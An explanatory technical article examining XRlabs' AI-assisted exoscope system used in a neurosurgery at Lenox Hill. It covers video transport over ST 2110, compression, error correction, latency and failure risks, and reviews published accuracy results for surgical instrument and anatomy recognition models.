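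XRlabs has not published the date of the operation. It took place before 10 March 2026, when the engineering post appeared, and may well have been in 2025. On 5 January 2026, XRlabs mentioned "initial use in neurosurgery" as part of an evaluation already under way. If the Lenox Hill operation was the first on a patient, that phrase probably refers to it, unless the earlier use involved a different exoscope or did not affect what the surgeon saw. The operation is unlikely to have happened much before August 2025, when NVIDIA put the computer that ran the software on general sale.

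### What was new, and what Olympus did not do

The headline claim is that this was the first use on a patient of real-time "physical AI" integrated with the ORBEYE in neurosurgery. (Physical AI is NVIDIA's term for AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it through machines.) That claim is narrow, covering one model of exoscope in one specialty. On the broader claim, XRlabs said only that it believed no one had previously documented the use of any exoscope with physical AI in neurosurgery.

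XRlabs also called the operation the first clinical deployment of Jetson Thor, without qualification. This is plausible because the computer is so new, but NVIDIA has named another surgical user, LEM Surgical, whose Dynamis robot also runs on Thor. The claim would be false if that robot had already treated a patient using Thor, and NVIDIA did not say whether it had. XRlabs also described its product as the first "Surgical Intelligence" platform to work with any manufacturer's device, but Surgical Intelligence is the company's own marketing name, so probably no other company could have been first.

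Surgeons had already operated while wearing a Vision Pro. UC San Diego's *Why Surgeons Are Wearing the Apple Vision Pro in Operating Rooms* describes more than 20 minimally invasive operations in about a month in 2024. In October 2025 the eye surgeon Eric Rosenberg removed a cataract while viewing the eye in stereoscopic 3D through the same headset, and his team has since done hundreds more, according to Ophthalmology Management's *First Successful Cataract Case Performed With Mixed Reality Headset*. XRlabs did something close to this with a different microscope and a different organ. A month before XRlabs' announcement, the University of Pittsburgh claimed its own first, the removal of a pituitary tumour through the nose, in *Pitt/UPMC Team Performs First Mixed-Reality–Facilitated Endoscopic Endonasal Skull Base Surgery* (2026). XRlabs added live analysis of the video and a way to get high-quality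 video out of another company's exoscope.

In a disclosure at the end of the March release, XRlabs stated that Olympus had not developed, validated, certified or approved the system and did not endorse it. The surgeons used the ORBEYE as Olympus supplies it, and XRlabs took responsibility for everything it had added, including risk management and cybersecurity. One drawback of retrofitting is that Olympus's own testing covers the picture on the display it supplies, but not the picture after another company's software has processed and transmitted it. Another is that XRlabs has to check its system again whenever Olympus changes the video output.

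### From the exoscope to the computer

ST 2110 is a group of standards for sending professional video over a computer network instead of an ordinary video cable such as HDMI, which connects one output to one input. The standards come from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers (SMPTE), and broadcasters use them to move pictures around studios. *ST 2110 Source Operator* (Cleveley-Jones, 2026) documents the program that XRlabs wrote to receive this video. The program handles ST 2110-20, the part of the standard for uncompressed pictures.

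The sender cuts each frame into small packets. Each packet carries a strip of pixels, labelled with its line in the picture and its position along that line. The sender addresses the packets to a multicast group, and the network delivers a copy to every device that has joined the group, so a computer can join without any change to the sender. The sender does not wait for confirmation or resend lost packets, which keeps the timing regular but leaves the receiver to handle any gaps.

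XRlabs wrote that many high-end imaging devices already produce ST 2110 video, but it is less clear that the ORBEYE at Lenox Hill did so by itself. *Add ST2110 source operator for SMPTE ST 2110-20 video ingestion* (Ollie-cj, 2026), the original submission of the code to a public repository, reported testing it with a source from Blackmagic Design, which makes converters that turn the signal from an ordinary video cable into ST 2110. XRlabs may have used one in New York, which would still have left the exoscope unmodified.

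The amount of data is large. The post's sample program expects a picture 3,840 pixels wide and 2,160 high, sixty times a second. Cleveley-Jones gives the usual format as 2.5 bytes, or 20 bits, per pixel. So the stream needs

3,840 × 2,160 × 60 × 20 ≈ 9.95 billion bits per second

or about 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). It takes only 20 bits because the eye sees fine detail in brightness better than in colour. Each pixel has its own 10-bit brightness value, while two neighbouring pixels share a pair of 10-bit colour values. Other formats need more or less:

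| Format | Bits per pixel | One 4K stream | Stereo pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST 2110 video, 10-bit with shared colour | 20 | 10.0 Gbit/s | 19.9 Gbit/s |
| RGB, 8-bit with full colour | 24 | 11.9 Gbit/s | 23.9 Gbit/s |
| NV12, 8-bit with less colour detail, for video encoders | 12 | 6.0 Gbit/s | 11.9 Gbit/s |

A 4K frame takes about 14,300 packets of the standard maximum size, so a stream needs more than 850,000 packets a second. The packet headers add a few per cent, enough to push even a single stream past what a 10-gigabit network connection can carry.

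These figures assume the sample program matches what ran in the operating theatre, and it may not. The examples in Cleveley-Jones's documentation use 1080p video (1,920 by 1,080 pixels) at 50 frames a second, which needs only about 2 Gbit/s. The sample program also receives a single stream, whereas a 3D picture needs a view for each eye. XRlabs could have received two streams, or both views could have shared one frame, which would halve the detail for each eye.

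### Inside the Jetson Thor

NVIDIA rates Jetson Thor at 2,070 trillion operations a second with low-precision 4-bit numbers. At sixty frames a second, that is about 34 trillion operations per frame, though real programs rarely get near this peak. Moving video uses little of this capacity, which is for the models that recognise instruments and anatomy.

The software framework is Holoscan, NVIDIA's toolkit for live sensor data. NVIDIA describes a Holoscan application as a connected graph of operators. Each operator does one job, such as receiving video or converting colours, and passes the result to the next. XRlabs published its receiving operator on HoloHub, NVIDIA's public repository of Holoscan components, where other developers can use and inspect it. XRlabs' *ST 2110-20 Video Reception Demo* (2026) demonstrates the operator in a small program that receives video, converts it and displays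 it on a monitor. The published code doesn't include the recognition models, the error correction or the wireless link.

The operator first rebuilds the frame, reading packets in batches and using their labels to put each strip in the right place. It has three areas of memory, so it can assemble one frame while the other two hold finished ones. A lost packet at this stage does little harm because it contains about 580 pixels from a single line, and the next frame replaces them a sixtieth of a second later.

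XRlabs wrote in its engineering post that the operator rebuilds frames directly in the memory of the graphics processor, the chip that handles images and runs AI models. According to Cleveley-Jones, the operator first assembles the frame in "pinned" memory, which the operating system can't move elsewhere, and then copies it to the graphics processor. On most computers that copy would cross from one set of memory chips to another. On a Jetson the main processor and the graphics processor share the same memory, and copying a 21-megabyte frame should take well under a millisecond. XRlabs' description is therefore loose, but the difference hardly matters for speed. Ollie-cj chose Linux's ordinary networking so that the code would run across the whole Jetson family, and added that shared memory reduces the benefit of a more specialised route into the graphics processor.

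Next comes colour conversion. Screens need red, green and blue, while the exoscope's video has a brightness *Y* and two colour differences, *Cb* and *Cr*. With *Y* on a scale from 0 to 1, and the colour differences from −0.5 to 0.5, the conversion for high-definition video is

*R* = *Y* + 1.575 *Cr*
*G* = *Y* − 0.187 *Cb* − 0.468 *Cr*
*B* = *Y* + 1.856 *Cb*

The graphics processor can do this for millions of pixels in parallel. The published operator also rounds each value from 10 bits to 8, reducing 1,024 possible levels to 256. The loss is small and would not be visible on most screens, but XRlabs gives quality as a reason for choosing ST 2110, and some of that quality is lost before the video leaves the computer.

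The frame then has to go to both the display and the recognition models. XRlabs warned other developers that when one operator feeds several others, a slow one can hold up the rest. For example, if a recognition model needs 40 milliseconds for each frame, a new frame arrives every 16.7 milliseconds, and the operators have to wait for one another, the live picture drops from sixty frames a second to twenty-five. XRlabs recommended running the branches on separate threads or asynchronously, so that the display doesn't have to wait for the model.

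### Compression before the wireless link

The headset is wireless, and its connection can't carry 10 Gbit/s. A Wi-Fi 6 device with two antennas can reach about 2.4 Gbit/s in theory, and much less in a real room with people moving about. If 500 megabits per second (Mbit/s) were reliably available, a single 4K stream would have to be compressed by a factor of 20 and a stereo pair by a factor of 40. A cautious designer would aim for perhaps 100 Mbit/s in total, which would mean compressing the pair by a factor of about 200.

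XRlabs must therefore have compressed the video, reduced its resolution or frame rate, or both. It has not disclosed which. The sample program doesn't compress video. It passes full-colour frames to the error-correction operator and then to a local display. Sending those frames wirelessly would take more than 14 Gbit/s, including the repair data, so the sample can't be the whole program used in the operation. The missing part is most likely a hardware video encoder. XRlabs mentioned that the operator's NV12 output suits such encoders, and NVIDIA's *New Reference Applications for Edge AI Developers on HoloHub* announced Holoscan operators for H.264, a common compression standard.

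Encoders like H.264 save most of their space by sending an occasional complete frame and, in between, mainly what has changed. This works well when the surgeon is dissecting slowly under a still camera. Compression is hardest when blood suddenly fills the view, because almost everything changes at once. The encoder then has to send more data, which takes longer, or send a blurrier picture. XRlabs used unexpected bleeding as its example of when fast response is critical.

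In compressed video, later frames build on earlier ones, so a lost packet can smear part of the picture until the encoder sends fresh data for that area. This is why XRlabs put its error correction just before the wireless link.

### Repairing lost packets

A receiver could request a lost packet again, but the request and the reply both take time. Forward error correction avoids the wait by sending some extra data in advance. In the simplest version, the sender creates a repair packet by combining two packets bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. If the packets are 1011 and 0110, the repair packet is 1101. If 1011 is lost, the receiver can recover it by combining the other two packets in the same way.

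XRlabs' sample program sets a "block size" of 20 and a "redundancy" of 4. It doesn't define either term, and XRlabs has not published the operator. The natural interpretation is that the sender adds 4 repair packets to every 20 packets of video, which increases the data by 20%. (If the 20 included the repair packets, the increase would be 25%.)

How much this protects the picture depends on the code. A strong code, such as Reed–Solomon, treats 20 values from the video as points on a curve and sends 4 more points from the same curve. Any 20 of the 24 are enough to work out the curve, so the receiver can lose any 4. If each packet has a probability *p* of getting lost, independently of the others, the chance that a block is beyond repair is

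Σ C(24, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)²⁴⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 5 to 24

At a loss rate of 1%, the chance that a block fails is about 3.6 in a million. A 100 Mbit/s stream in packets of 1,200 bytes has about 520 blocks a second, so a block would fail roughly once every nine minutes. Without correction, about a hundred packets would go missing every second. But at a loss rate of 5%, about three blocks would fail every second even with correction.

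The operator's name, FecInterleaveOp, suggests it might use a simpler code. Interleaving means spreading neighbouring packets over different groups, because wireless losses tend to come in bursts. With these settings, packets 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 could share one repair packet, packets 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 another, and so on. If a burst destroys four packets in a row, each group loses only one, and the receiver can restore them all. But it can't repair two losses in the same group, which would happen about three times a second at a random loss rate of 1%. So, depending on the code, the same two settings could mean a glitch every nine minutes or several every second.

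The sender could also interleave packets from several blocks. If it sends one packet from each of five blocks in turn, a burst of 20 lost packets removes only 4 from each block, which a strong code can repair. This adds delay. At the rates above, one block takes about 2 milliseconds to send and five take nearly 10, and the receiver may have to wait for most of them before it can fill a gap.

### How late the picture arrives

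In the engineering post, XRlabs described the result as having "negligible perceived latency" but gave no figure. Perception is a poor substitute for measurement because people adapt to a constant delay and may stop noticing it while still working more slowly. A surgeon trying a new system may also be concentrating on other things.

Sending a frame to the headset adds roughly 30 to 75 milliseconds to whatever delay the exoscope itself has. A frame's packets arrive spread over most of the 16.7 milliseconds before the next frame, so reassembly takes nearly that long. Copying and colour conversion might add 1 or 2 milliseconds, encoding and decoding 5 to 17 each, and transmission with error correction 4 to 12. The headset redraws its screens about ninety times a second, so a finished frame may wait up to 11 milliseconds to be displayed. Apart from the reassembly time and the wait for the screen,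 these figures are guesses at what good hardware can do, not measurements of XRlabs' system.

The closest public measurement is from a student project at the University of Washington. In *CARE*, Wang (2025) sent HDMI video through a capture card and a MacBook to a Vision Pro. To measure the delay, Wang placed an ordinary monitor showing the same video beside the virtual one, recorded both through the headset, and counted the frames between a scene change on one and the same change on the other. At 1080p, the average delay was 70.8 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and 54.2 over a cable. At 4K, it was 198.8 over Wi-Fi and 214.8 over the cable.

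The cable probably appeared slower than Wi-Fi because the measurements were coarse. The median delays are all multiples of about 33 milliseconds, which suggests that the recording had thirty frames a second and could not capture smaller differences. The gap between 1080p and 4K is much too large to be explained this way. Since replacing Wi-Fi with a cable made little difference, most of the extra delay at 4K probably came from processing the larger frames. XRlabs has a better design for this, with a shorter path and a graphics processor that handles most of the computation, so it may well be faster. But the 71-millisecond delay for 1080p video on a Vision Pro does not show that 4K video would arrive as quickly.

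Wang cites two other systems with delays of about 300 milliseconds, one with 54 to 70, and one with less than 10 at 1080p. Wang also gives an industry standard of under 100 milliseconds for live surgical video, with some advanced systems aiming for under 50. The standard is a sensible engineering target, but it doesn't show at what delay surgeons start to make mistakes.

Research on remote surgery suggests how much delay surgeons can tolerate. In 2001 surgeons in New York used a robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg, and the picture lagged their movements by about 155 milliseconds. In 2014 Song Xu and colleagues had people do exercises on a robotic surgery simulator with delays of up to a second. The effect on performance was mild up to about 200 milliseconds and grew steeply with longer delays. By that standard, a system in the range estimated above would be usable,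 and one as slow as Wang's at 4K would be borderline.

Neurosurgery through an exoscope may tolerate less delay than robotic surgery. A surgeon at a robot's console feels little or nothing of the tissue, so there can't be much mismatch between sight and touch. At Lenox Hill the surgeons held the instruments themselves and felt contact immediately, but saw it later. Magnification also makes the lag look bigger. Briefly's *Maimonides Health adopts ORBEYE Exoscope system for surgeries* gives the ORBEYE's maximum magnification as 26 times. If an instrument tip moves at 5 millimetres a second and the picture is 70 milliseconds late, the tip is 0.35 millimetres from where it appears to be, which looks like 9 millimetres on the monitor at full magnification. The surgeon can compensate by moving more slowly, but the operation then takes longer.

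Turning the head, at least, should not cause trouble. If the headset shows the exoscope's picture on a virtual screen, it can redraw that screen in the right place as the head moves, even when the video is delayed.

A steady delay is also easier to work with than a changing one. One of XRlabs' lessons from the operation was that latency has to stay stable when network conditions fluctuate. Buffers can make this harder. Cleveley-Jones recommends letting the computer store up to 268 million bytes of incoming packets, enough for about 13 frames of 4K video, to prevent losses if the program pauses briefly. But if the program falls behind and works through the backlog in order, the surgeon could be watching events from a fifth of a second ago. For surgery, it is usually better to discard old frames and show the newest.

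XRlabs could settle most of this with an inexpensive test. It could put a flashing light under the exoscope, film the light and the headset's screen together with a high-speed camera, and publish the typical and worst delays over several hours. For a surgeon, the most important comparison is with the exoscope's own monitor, which already has some delay.

### If the picture stops

Neither the engineering post nor the March release explains what the surgeon sees if the link fails. A frozen picture is the most dangerous possibility because, unlike a black screen, a frozen view of a motionless operating field looks normal until the surgeon moves an instrument and the picture doesn't change. A well-designed system would check the age of each frame. If nothing new arrived for a tenth of a second, or six frames, it could replace the picture with a warning, leaving the surgeon with the headset's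 view of the room.

If the headset video failed, the natural fallback would be the exoscope's own display. According to Briefly, the ORBEYE normally shows its picture on a 55-inch 3D monitor. XRlabs calls the headset a viewing option and writes that its system preserves the surgeon's usual view, so the monitor was probably on throughout the operation. If the monitor gets its picture straight from the exoscope, it would keep working even if the Jetson Thor crashed.

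Switching to the monitor could take half a minute, though, and a surgeon cannot go that long without a clear view when an artery in the brain has torn. This type of 3D monitor shows both eyes' views together, and the surgeon needs special glasses to separate them. Through the headset's cameras, the image would probably look doubled. Someone would have to switch the monitor to a flat picture, or replace the surgeon's headset with the glasses, without touching anything sterile. A second surgeon already wearing the glasses and watching the monitor could take over at once. XRlabs has not disclosed whether Langer and D'Amico divided the work this way.

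The headset itself can also fail. A Vision Pro runs for only two to two and a half hours on its battery pack, so a longer operation needs mains power or a planned change of battery. If the headset shuts down, the wearer sees nothing. With see-through lenses, like those of the Magic Leap 2 at Imperial, the wearer could still see the patient.

XRlabs plans to move from Jetson Thor to IGX Thor, a version of the computer that NVIDIA designed for settings where failures are dangerous. That should make the computer less likely to crash, but it would not help with a weak wireless signal or a dead headset. The hospital needs a procedure for those problems that the team has rehearsed, just as it prepares for a power cut.

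## What the software has to recognise during an operation

A co-pilot has to recognise what the video contains as well as deliver it reliably to the surgeon. XRlabs announced several recognition functions in January and March 2026. In January, it described the whole system as under development. In March, after the Lenox Hill operation, it wrote about some functions in the present tense and said it would keep refining others.

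| Function | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument tracking | In development | In use, according to XRlabs |
| Scene recognition | In development, as "real-time AI analysis" | In use, according to XRlabs, but key anatomical regions still on the list for refinement |
| Voice control | No mention | In use, according to XRlabs |
| Gaze control | No mention | In use, according to XRlabs |
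| Automatic framing | Development goal | Development goal |
| Automatic focus | No mention | Development goal |
| Help suited to the stage of the operation | Development goal | Development goal |

When Langer, the lead surgeon, praised the system in the release, he named tool tracking and speech control but not scene recognition or gaze control. The engineering post from XRlabs is vaguer. It mentions "XRlabs overlays" in the headset without describing them, and presents the video code as part of a "larger arc" that includes "real-time tool understanding" and "anatomy-aware guidance". The post's sample program has no recognition step, but that is weak evidence that the system lacked one, since the program also omits the compression that the wireless link must have needed. Some instrument tracking probably ran at Lenox Hill, but it is unclear whether the software recognised any anatomy.

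### How researchers score recognition

To test a model, researchers compare its output with outlines that people have drawn on frames kept out of the training data. Call the pixels that really belong to a structure *A* and the pixels that the model marked *B*. The two usual scores are the Dice score and intersection over union (IoU):

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

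Suppose a structure covers 10,000 pixels, and the model marks 9,000, of which 8,500 are correct. Dice is 17,000 / 19,000, or 0.89. The two areas together cover 10,500 pixels, so IoU is 8,500 / 10,500, or 0.81. The formula Dice = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU) converts one score to the other. A Dice of 0.89 in one paper is therefore no better than an IoU of 0.81 in another.

Neither score distinguishes between marking too much and marking too little. Precision, the share of marked pixels that are correct, is 94% in this example. Recall, the share of the true structure that the model found, is 85%. For an artery that the surgeon must avoid, recall usually matters more than precision.

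Small errors also lower Dice and IoU more on thin objects. If the outline of an organ 200 pixels wide is one pixel too far to the right, Dice is still 0.995. The same error on a vessel 4 pixels wide lowers Dice to 0.75.

AP50 is a common score for models that draw boxes instead of outlines. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, and the score averages the model's precision over different levels of recall. AP50 scores are not comparable with Dice scores.

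### Finding the instruments

The simplest way to find a tool is detection, which puts a box round it. *Bibliometric analysis of deep learning for surgical instrument segmentation, detection and tracking* (2026) found that influential early studies often used only detection, because rough positions were enough for analysing the course of an operation. Newer work increasingly goes on to segmentation, which marks the tool's exact pixels. A box would be enough to keep forceps in the middle of the view, but an outline is better for drawing labels that don't cover the tool.

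*ATLAS* (De Jong, Jaspers and colleagues, 2026) describes a current design for outlining both tools and anatomy. The model cuts each frame into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It adds 100 "queries", which are lists of numbers tuned in training to pick out objects. The model then combines information from all the patches and queries, and each query produces a class, such as "liver" or "tool", and a mask that marks where the object is.

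Before any of this, the software shrinks the frame to 256 by 256 pixels. A 4K exoscope frame is 3,840 pixels wide, so a needle or vessel 30 pixels across would shrink to 2 pixels. A developer could avoid this by analysing a small area round the instrument tips at full resolution, but the software might then miss something elsewhere. *Microsurgical Instrument Segmentation for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2025) lists loss of resolution, low contrast and the small number of pixels that thin structures occupy among the main obstacles to segmenting them. The paper's model makes several passes over the picture to rejoin broken outlines, and improved mean IoU by 5.37% over competing methods.

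Instrument scores look best when a single class covers every tool. De Jong and colleagues' model scored 0.94 in Dice for a combined class of tools and camera. *A benchmark of methods for surgical instrument segmentation in endoscopic pituitary surgery* (Feeny, Wijekoon and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the harder task of telling 15 classes apart in 37,547 frames from 50 operations. The best model averaged 0.74. It scored 0.90 for Kerrison punches, which bite away bone, but 0.67 for bipolar forceps, which seal bleeding vessels, and 0.33 for nasal cutting forceps, the rarest class.

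How much this matters depends on the function. Automatic framing only requires the software to recognise that something is a tool, but inferring the stage of the operation from the tools in use requires it to identify each tool. Results also varied widely between models, with the weakest of the six averaging just 0.22 on the same frames. XRlabs has not disclosed which design it uses.

### Following them from frame to frame

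A tracker has to match the positions it predicts for known tools with the tools it detects in the new frame. A common method measures how much each predicted box overlaps each detected box, and chooses the pairing with the largest total overlap. Suppose the prediction for forceps A overlaps detection 1 by 0.7 and detection 2 by 0.5, while the prediction for forceps B overlaps them by 0.6 and 0.1. Detection 1 is the best match for both. If A is matched with detection 1 and B with detection 2, the total is 0.8. Swapping them raises the total to 1.1, so the tracker chooses that pairing. If a tool has no match, the tracker can keep its predicted position for a few frames before dropping the tool.

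De Jong and colleagues' model does without separate matching. It feeds the queries from one frame into the next:

*Q*ₜ = *L*(*Q̂*ₜ₋₁) + *Q*₀

Here *Q̂*ₜ₋₁ is the previous frame's output, *L* is a learned transformation, and *Q*₀ is a fixed starting set that lets the model pick up objects that have just come into view. A query that outlined the suction tube in one frame starts the next frame with information about the tube. When the researchers removed this link, the Dice score hardly changed but the outlines flickered more.

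Small errors accumulate during tracking, so a tracker that has to work for hours needs fresh detections all the time. De Jong and colleagues gave a general-purpose tracker a hand-drawn outline for the first frame of each clip and let it run uncorrected. Its Dice score had fallen to 0.77 by the end, even though most clips in the collection last less than half a minute. Further training on surgical video raised the final score to about 0.85.

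Even a very good detector will miss many frames. A four-hour operation at 60 frames a second has 864,000 frames, so a system that misses an instrument in 1% of them misses it in 8,640 frames, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds of video. A tracker can bridge nearly all of these misses if they are single frames scattered through the operation. But smoke and blood last for many frames, so misses tend to cluster, and are likely to do so when the surgeon is busiest. The longest gap is therefore more informative than the average.

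### Why anatomy is harder

Most instruments are rigid, and a given model looks the same in every patient, whereas tissue bends, bleeds and varies. Neighbouring structures often have almost the same colour and texture, and fat may hide half of a vessel. De Jong and colleagues point out that surgeons partly overcome these difficulties by using context, because they know which operation they are doing, how far it has got and what should appear next.

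De Jong and colleagues' dataset has 121,018 labelled frames from 100 videos, covering 14 kinds of abdominal and chest surgery. They tested their model on 20 videos kept out of training. It scored 0.94 for tools and 0.89 for the liver, but 0.35 for arteries and 0.17 for major nerves. Arteries and nerves are thin, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. In an example from one bowel operation, the model outlined the instruments correctly but missed a thin artery and vein in every frame. Human annotators didn't agree perfectly either, with a mean Dice of 0.85 between the first and second annotators, compared with 0.70 for the model.

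The most thoroughly studied operation in neurosurgery is the removal of pituitary tumours through the nose. The surgeon has to open the sella, the bony hollow that holds the gland, without hitting the carotid arteries on either side. In *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation...*, Khan, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on video from 97 patients at one London hospital and tested it on 13 other patients. It scored 0.86 for the sella and 0.22 for the carotids. It found less than 14% of the carotid pixels, and nearly half of what it marked as carotid was something else.

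Some errors are much worse than others, so a low score for the arteries doesn't fully measure the danger. When Khan and colleagues used an early version in the operating theatre, it marked part of the carotid region as sella, which would make a dangerous place look safe to open. They corrected such errors between sessions by adding training data and adjusting the software.

*F2PASeg* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher score in the same operation, but its model was given a box around each structure every ten frames, so it already had the structure's rough position. With 7,845 images from 120 videos, the model reached a mean Dice of 0.86 over six structures, including 0.78 for the bony bulge over the carotid. Three models that worked without boxes averaged between 0.24 and 0.28. The 0.86 mainly measures how well the model traces a structure that has already been located.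 During an operation, a person or another program would have to supply the boxes.

The study closest to XRlabs' setting, *The AENEAS Project* (Olei, Sarwin and colleagues, 2025), used microscope video of open brain surgery. It labelled 5,307 frames from 78 videos of one surgeon working through the Sylvian fissure, the cleft between the frontal and temporal lobes. The model was trained to draw boxes around structures, which is easier than outlining them. AP50 was 0.73 for the optic nerve and 0.67 for the carotid, but 0.05 for the olfactory nerve, and the mean over seven structures was 0.39. The model often confused the coverings of the frontal and temporal lobes, which look alike and differ mainly in position.

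Olei and colleagues expected structures to be harder for software to recognise through a microscope than through an endoscope in the nose. An endoscope goes down much the same corridor every time, and the structures appear in the same order and arrangement. A microscope can view the same artery from almost any angle, only a shallow layer is in focus, and less light reaches the deeper parts. An exoscope also moves around above the patient, so it shares at least the problem of changing angles. The carotid is not always hard to recognise. The software probably recognised it better in this study because the surgeon had exposed it, whereas in pituitary surgery it mostly lies behind bone.

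### Recognising the stage of the operation

A program that recognises the stage of an operation usually summarises each frame and then analyses the sequence of summaries, since one frame could belong to several stages. Williams, Duvaux and colleagues (2025) developed a network that does this for operations on a benign tumour of the balance nerve (*Automated Operative Phase and Step Recognition in Vestibular Schwannoma Surgery*). Knowing the stage also helps a program recognise anatomy. When de Jong and colleagues removed the part of their model that represents the stage, its Dice score fell from 0.70 to 0.67.

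*Predicting future surgical steps during MCA aneurysm clipping using a multimodal transformer* (2026) attempts to forecast what the surgeon will do next, which is closer to XRlabs' "workflow-aware assistance". The researchers divided the operation into 12 steps and used 25 recordings of one surgeon, 18 for training and 7 for testing. They selected uncomplicated cases and excluded giant and recurrent aneurysms. That is reasonable for early research, but surgeons would probably value help most in the cases the study excluded.

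### How fast the model has to be

De Jong and colleagues' largest model needs 13.2 milliseconds per frame on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. That just fits into the 16.7 milliseconds available at 60 frames a second. Their smallest model takes 3.8 milliseconds, but its Dice score is 0.57, compared with 0.70 for the largest. Chen and colleagues' model runs at 28.57 frames a second, less than half the rate of the video in XRlabs' sample program. Analysing both views of a stereo picture would double the work.

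Khan and colleagues used an NVIDIA computer and the same Holoscan framework as XRlabs, with video at 24 frames a second. The overlay appeared 50 to 100 milliseconds after capture, a delay of about one to two and a half frames. This is the best public guide to the delay XRlabs might achieve with recognition included, though the computers and models differ. The delay matters less for anatomy than for tools. Olei and colleagues argue that a scene under the microscope changes slowly, so it is more important to avoid confusing structures than to detect them in every frame.

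### Blood, smoke and unfamiliar hospitals

Blood hides edges and gives different tissues the same colour, smoke reduces contrast, and an instrument can cover the structure the software is outlining. Published scores often understate these problems because researchers tend to choose usable frames. Feeny and colleagues, for example, left out frames in which blur, smoke or fluid obscured the whole view.

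*Test-time adaptation for surgical instrument segmentation under visual degradations* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a public set of robotic surgery videos with artificial blood, smoke, blur and darkness added at three levels of severity. In severe low light, an ordinary model's Dice score for instruments was 0.33 on sequences kept out of training, while a version that adjusted itself to the incoming video scored 0.81. The ordinary model did better in 10 of the 12 conditions, so self-adjustment is a poor general remedy, but the low-light result is relevant to neurosurgery, where the surgeon often works at the bottom of a deep, narrow opening.

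Occlusion also caused trouble in real operations, where an instrument passing in front of the anatomy distorted Khan and colleagues' outline of it. Chen and colleagues prepared their model for this by pasting instruments from some videos into others, which raised its score for the carotid bulge from 0.74 to 0.78.

Many conditions can change at once when a model is used at a new hospital. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery* (2026), a review, warns that models are highly sensitive to differences in endoscopes, white balance, bleeding, dirt on the lens and surgical style. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses requires testing it on video from hospitals that were not in its training data.

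Outside neurosurgery, tests on video from sources not used in training have had encouraging results. *Real-time automatic detection of gynecological laparoscopic surgical instruments* (2025) describes a detector trained on video from two centres. It achieved a mean average precision of 91.75% there and, according to the researchers, performed robustly at a third. De Jong and colleagues ran their model unchanged on a separate public collection of gallbladder operations, and it matched a model trained specifically for that collection. Khan, Chen, Feeny, Olei and their colleagues, however, each took their test videos from the same collection as their training videos. *Artificial intelligence integration in surgery through hand and instrument tracking* (2025), a systematic review, also found a lack of extensive validation.

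Exoscopes differ in colour, sharpness and lighting. These differences are a bigger problem for XRlabs, which wants to work with any manufacturer's device, than for a company that sells its own camera. XRlabs would need to test its software on each exoscope model separately, preferably at more than one hospital.

### Moving the view automatically

Automatic framing connects recognition to a control loop. The software finds the instrument tips, compares their position with the centre of the view, and moves the view part of the way towards them. In its simplest form, the rule for each frame is

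*c*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *c* + *k*(*p* − *c*)

where *c* is the centre of the view, *p* is the point midway between the tips, and *k* is a fraction. At 60 frames a second, with *k* = 0.1, the view covers half the distance in about a ninth of a second, which would be unpleasant at high magnification. With *k* = 0.01 it takes just over a second. Designers usually add a dead zone as well, so that the view stays still until the tips have strayed some way from the middle.

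The easiest way to move the view is to show only part of the 4K picture and slide that window around, which requires no control over the exoscope. The resulting picture has less detail, since a window half as wide and half as high contains only 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The other way is to send commands to the exoscope, if it accepts them. Adjusting focus requires such commands, because cropping can't sharpen a blurred picture. The video feed is one-way and XRlabs used the ORBEYE unmodified, so automatic focus probably depends on a control connection that Olympus would have to provide or permit. XRlabs has not explained how it plans to do this.

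Moving the camera itself is also harder to do smoothly. Every movement changes the next picture, and the software can measure the effect only after a delay. If it makes another strong correction in the meantime, the view overshoots and swings back. A sliding window avoids the problem because moving the window does not change where the tips are in the full picture.

In both cases, a false detection can pull the view away from where the surgeon is working. Jiang and colleagues warn that segmentation errors can affect control decisions in this way. A cautious system would hold the view still whenever recognition became unreliable.

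Voice commands are simpler to recognise. The software converts speech to text and looks for one of a short list of commands. It needs a way to ignore ordinary conversation, such as a wake word. Gaze control uses cameras inside the headset to estimate where the wearer is looking. People look at many things without wanting anything to happen, so gaze is better for choosing a target than for giving a command. For instance, a surgeon might look at a vessel and say "centre". XRlabs has not described how its version works.

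### Training in simulation

Labelled surgical video is scarce because people with surgical knowledge have to draw or check the outlines. Khan and colleagues' 2,157 labelled frames would make 36 seconds of video at 60 frames a second. Simulation offers a way round this shortage. In January, XRlabs named Isaac for Healthcare, NVIDIA's toolkit for developing medical robots and testing them in virtual settings, as its framework for moving from simulation to real use.

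A developer using simulation builds 3D models of the anatomy and the tools, puts a virtual camera above them and renders pictures. The program records which object produced each pixel, so the labels are exact and need no manual work. The developer randomly varies the lighting, tissue colour, camera angle and tool positions so that the model doesn't rely on any one of them. The model then usually needs more training on real frames, followed by a test on real operations.

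Simulation is particularly useful for camera control because a simulator can render the view from wherever the software moves the camera, while a recording contains only the views that were filmed. Mistakes in simulation also put no patient at risk.

A model trained on simulated images may come to depend on features that real images lack, such as unnaturally clean edges, and can then score well in simulation but fail on real video. Jiang and colleagues cite research that narrows this gap by adapting a model with unlabelled real images. The gap is likely to be smaller for forceps, whose exact shape the manufacturer has on file, than for brain tissue, which sags, tears and bleeds. Simulation will therefore probably help XRlabs more with instruments and camera movement than with anatomy.

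XRlabs has published no figures showing how well any of this works. Its January and March releases give no number of training videos or labelled frames, no list of the instruments and structures the software recognises, and no accuracy score. The engineering post covers video transport. An XRlabs job advert lists "real-time CV/ML perception" (computer vision and machine learning) among the company's technologies but gives no results. The company may have good results that it is keeping for regulators or a journal. The most useful results to publish would be separate scores for each instrument and structure, measured at a hospital that supplied no training data, and the longest time the software lost track of a tool.

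## May to August 2026: a London hospital trial and the clinical evidence

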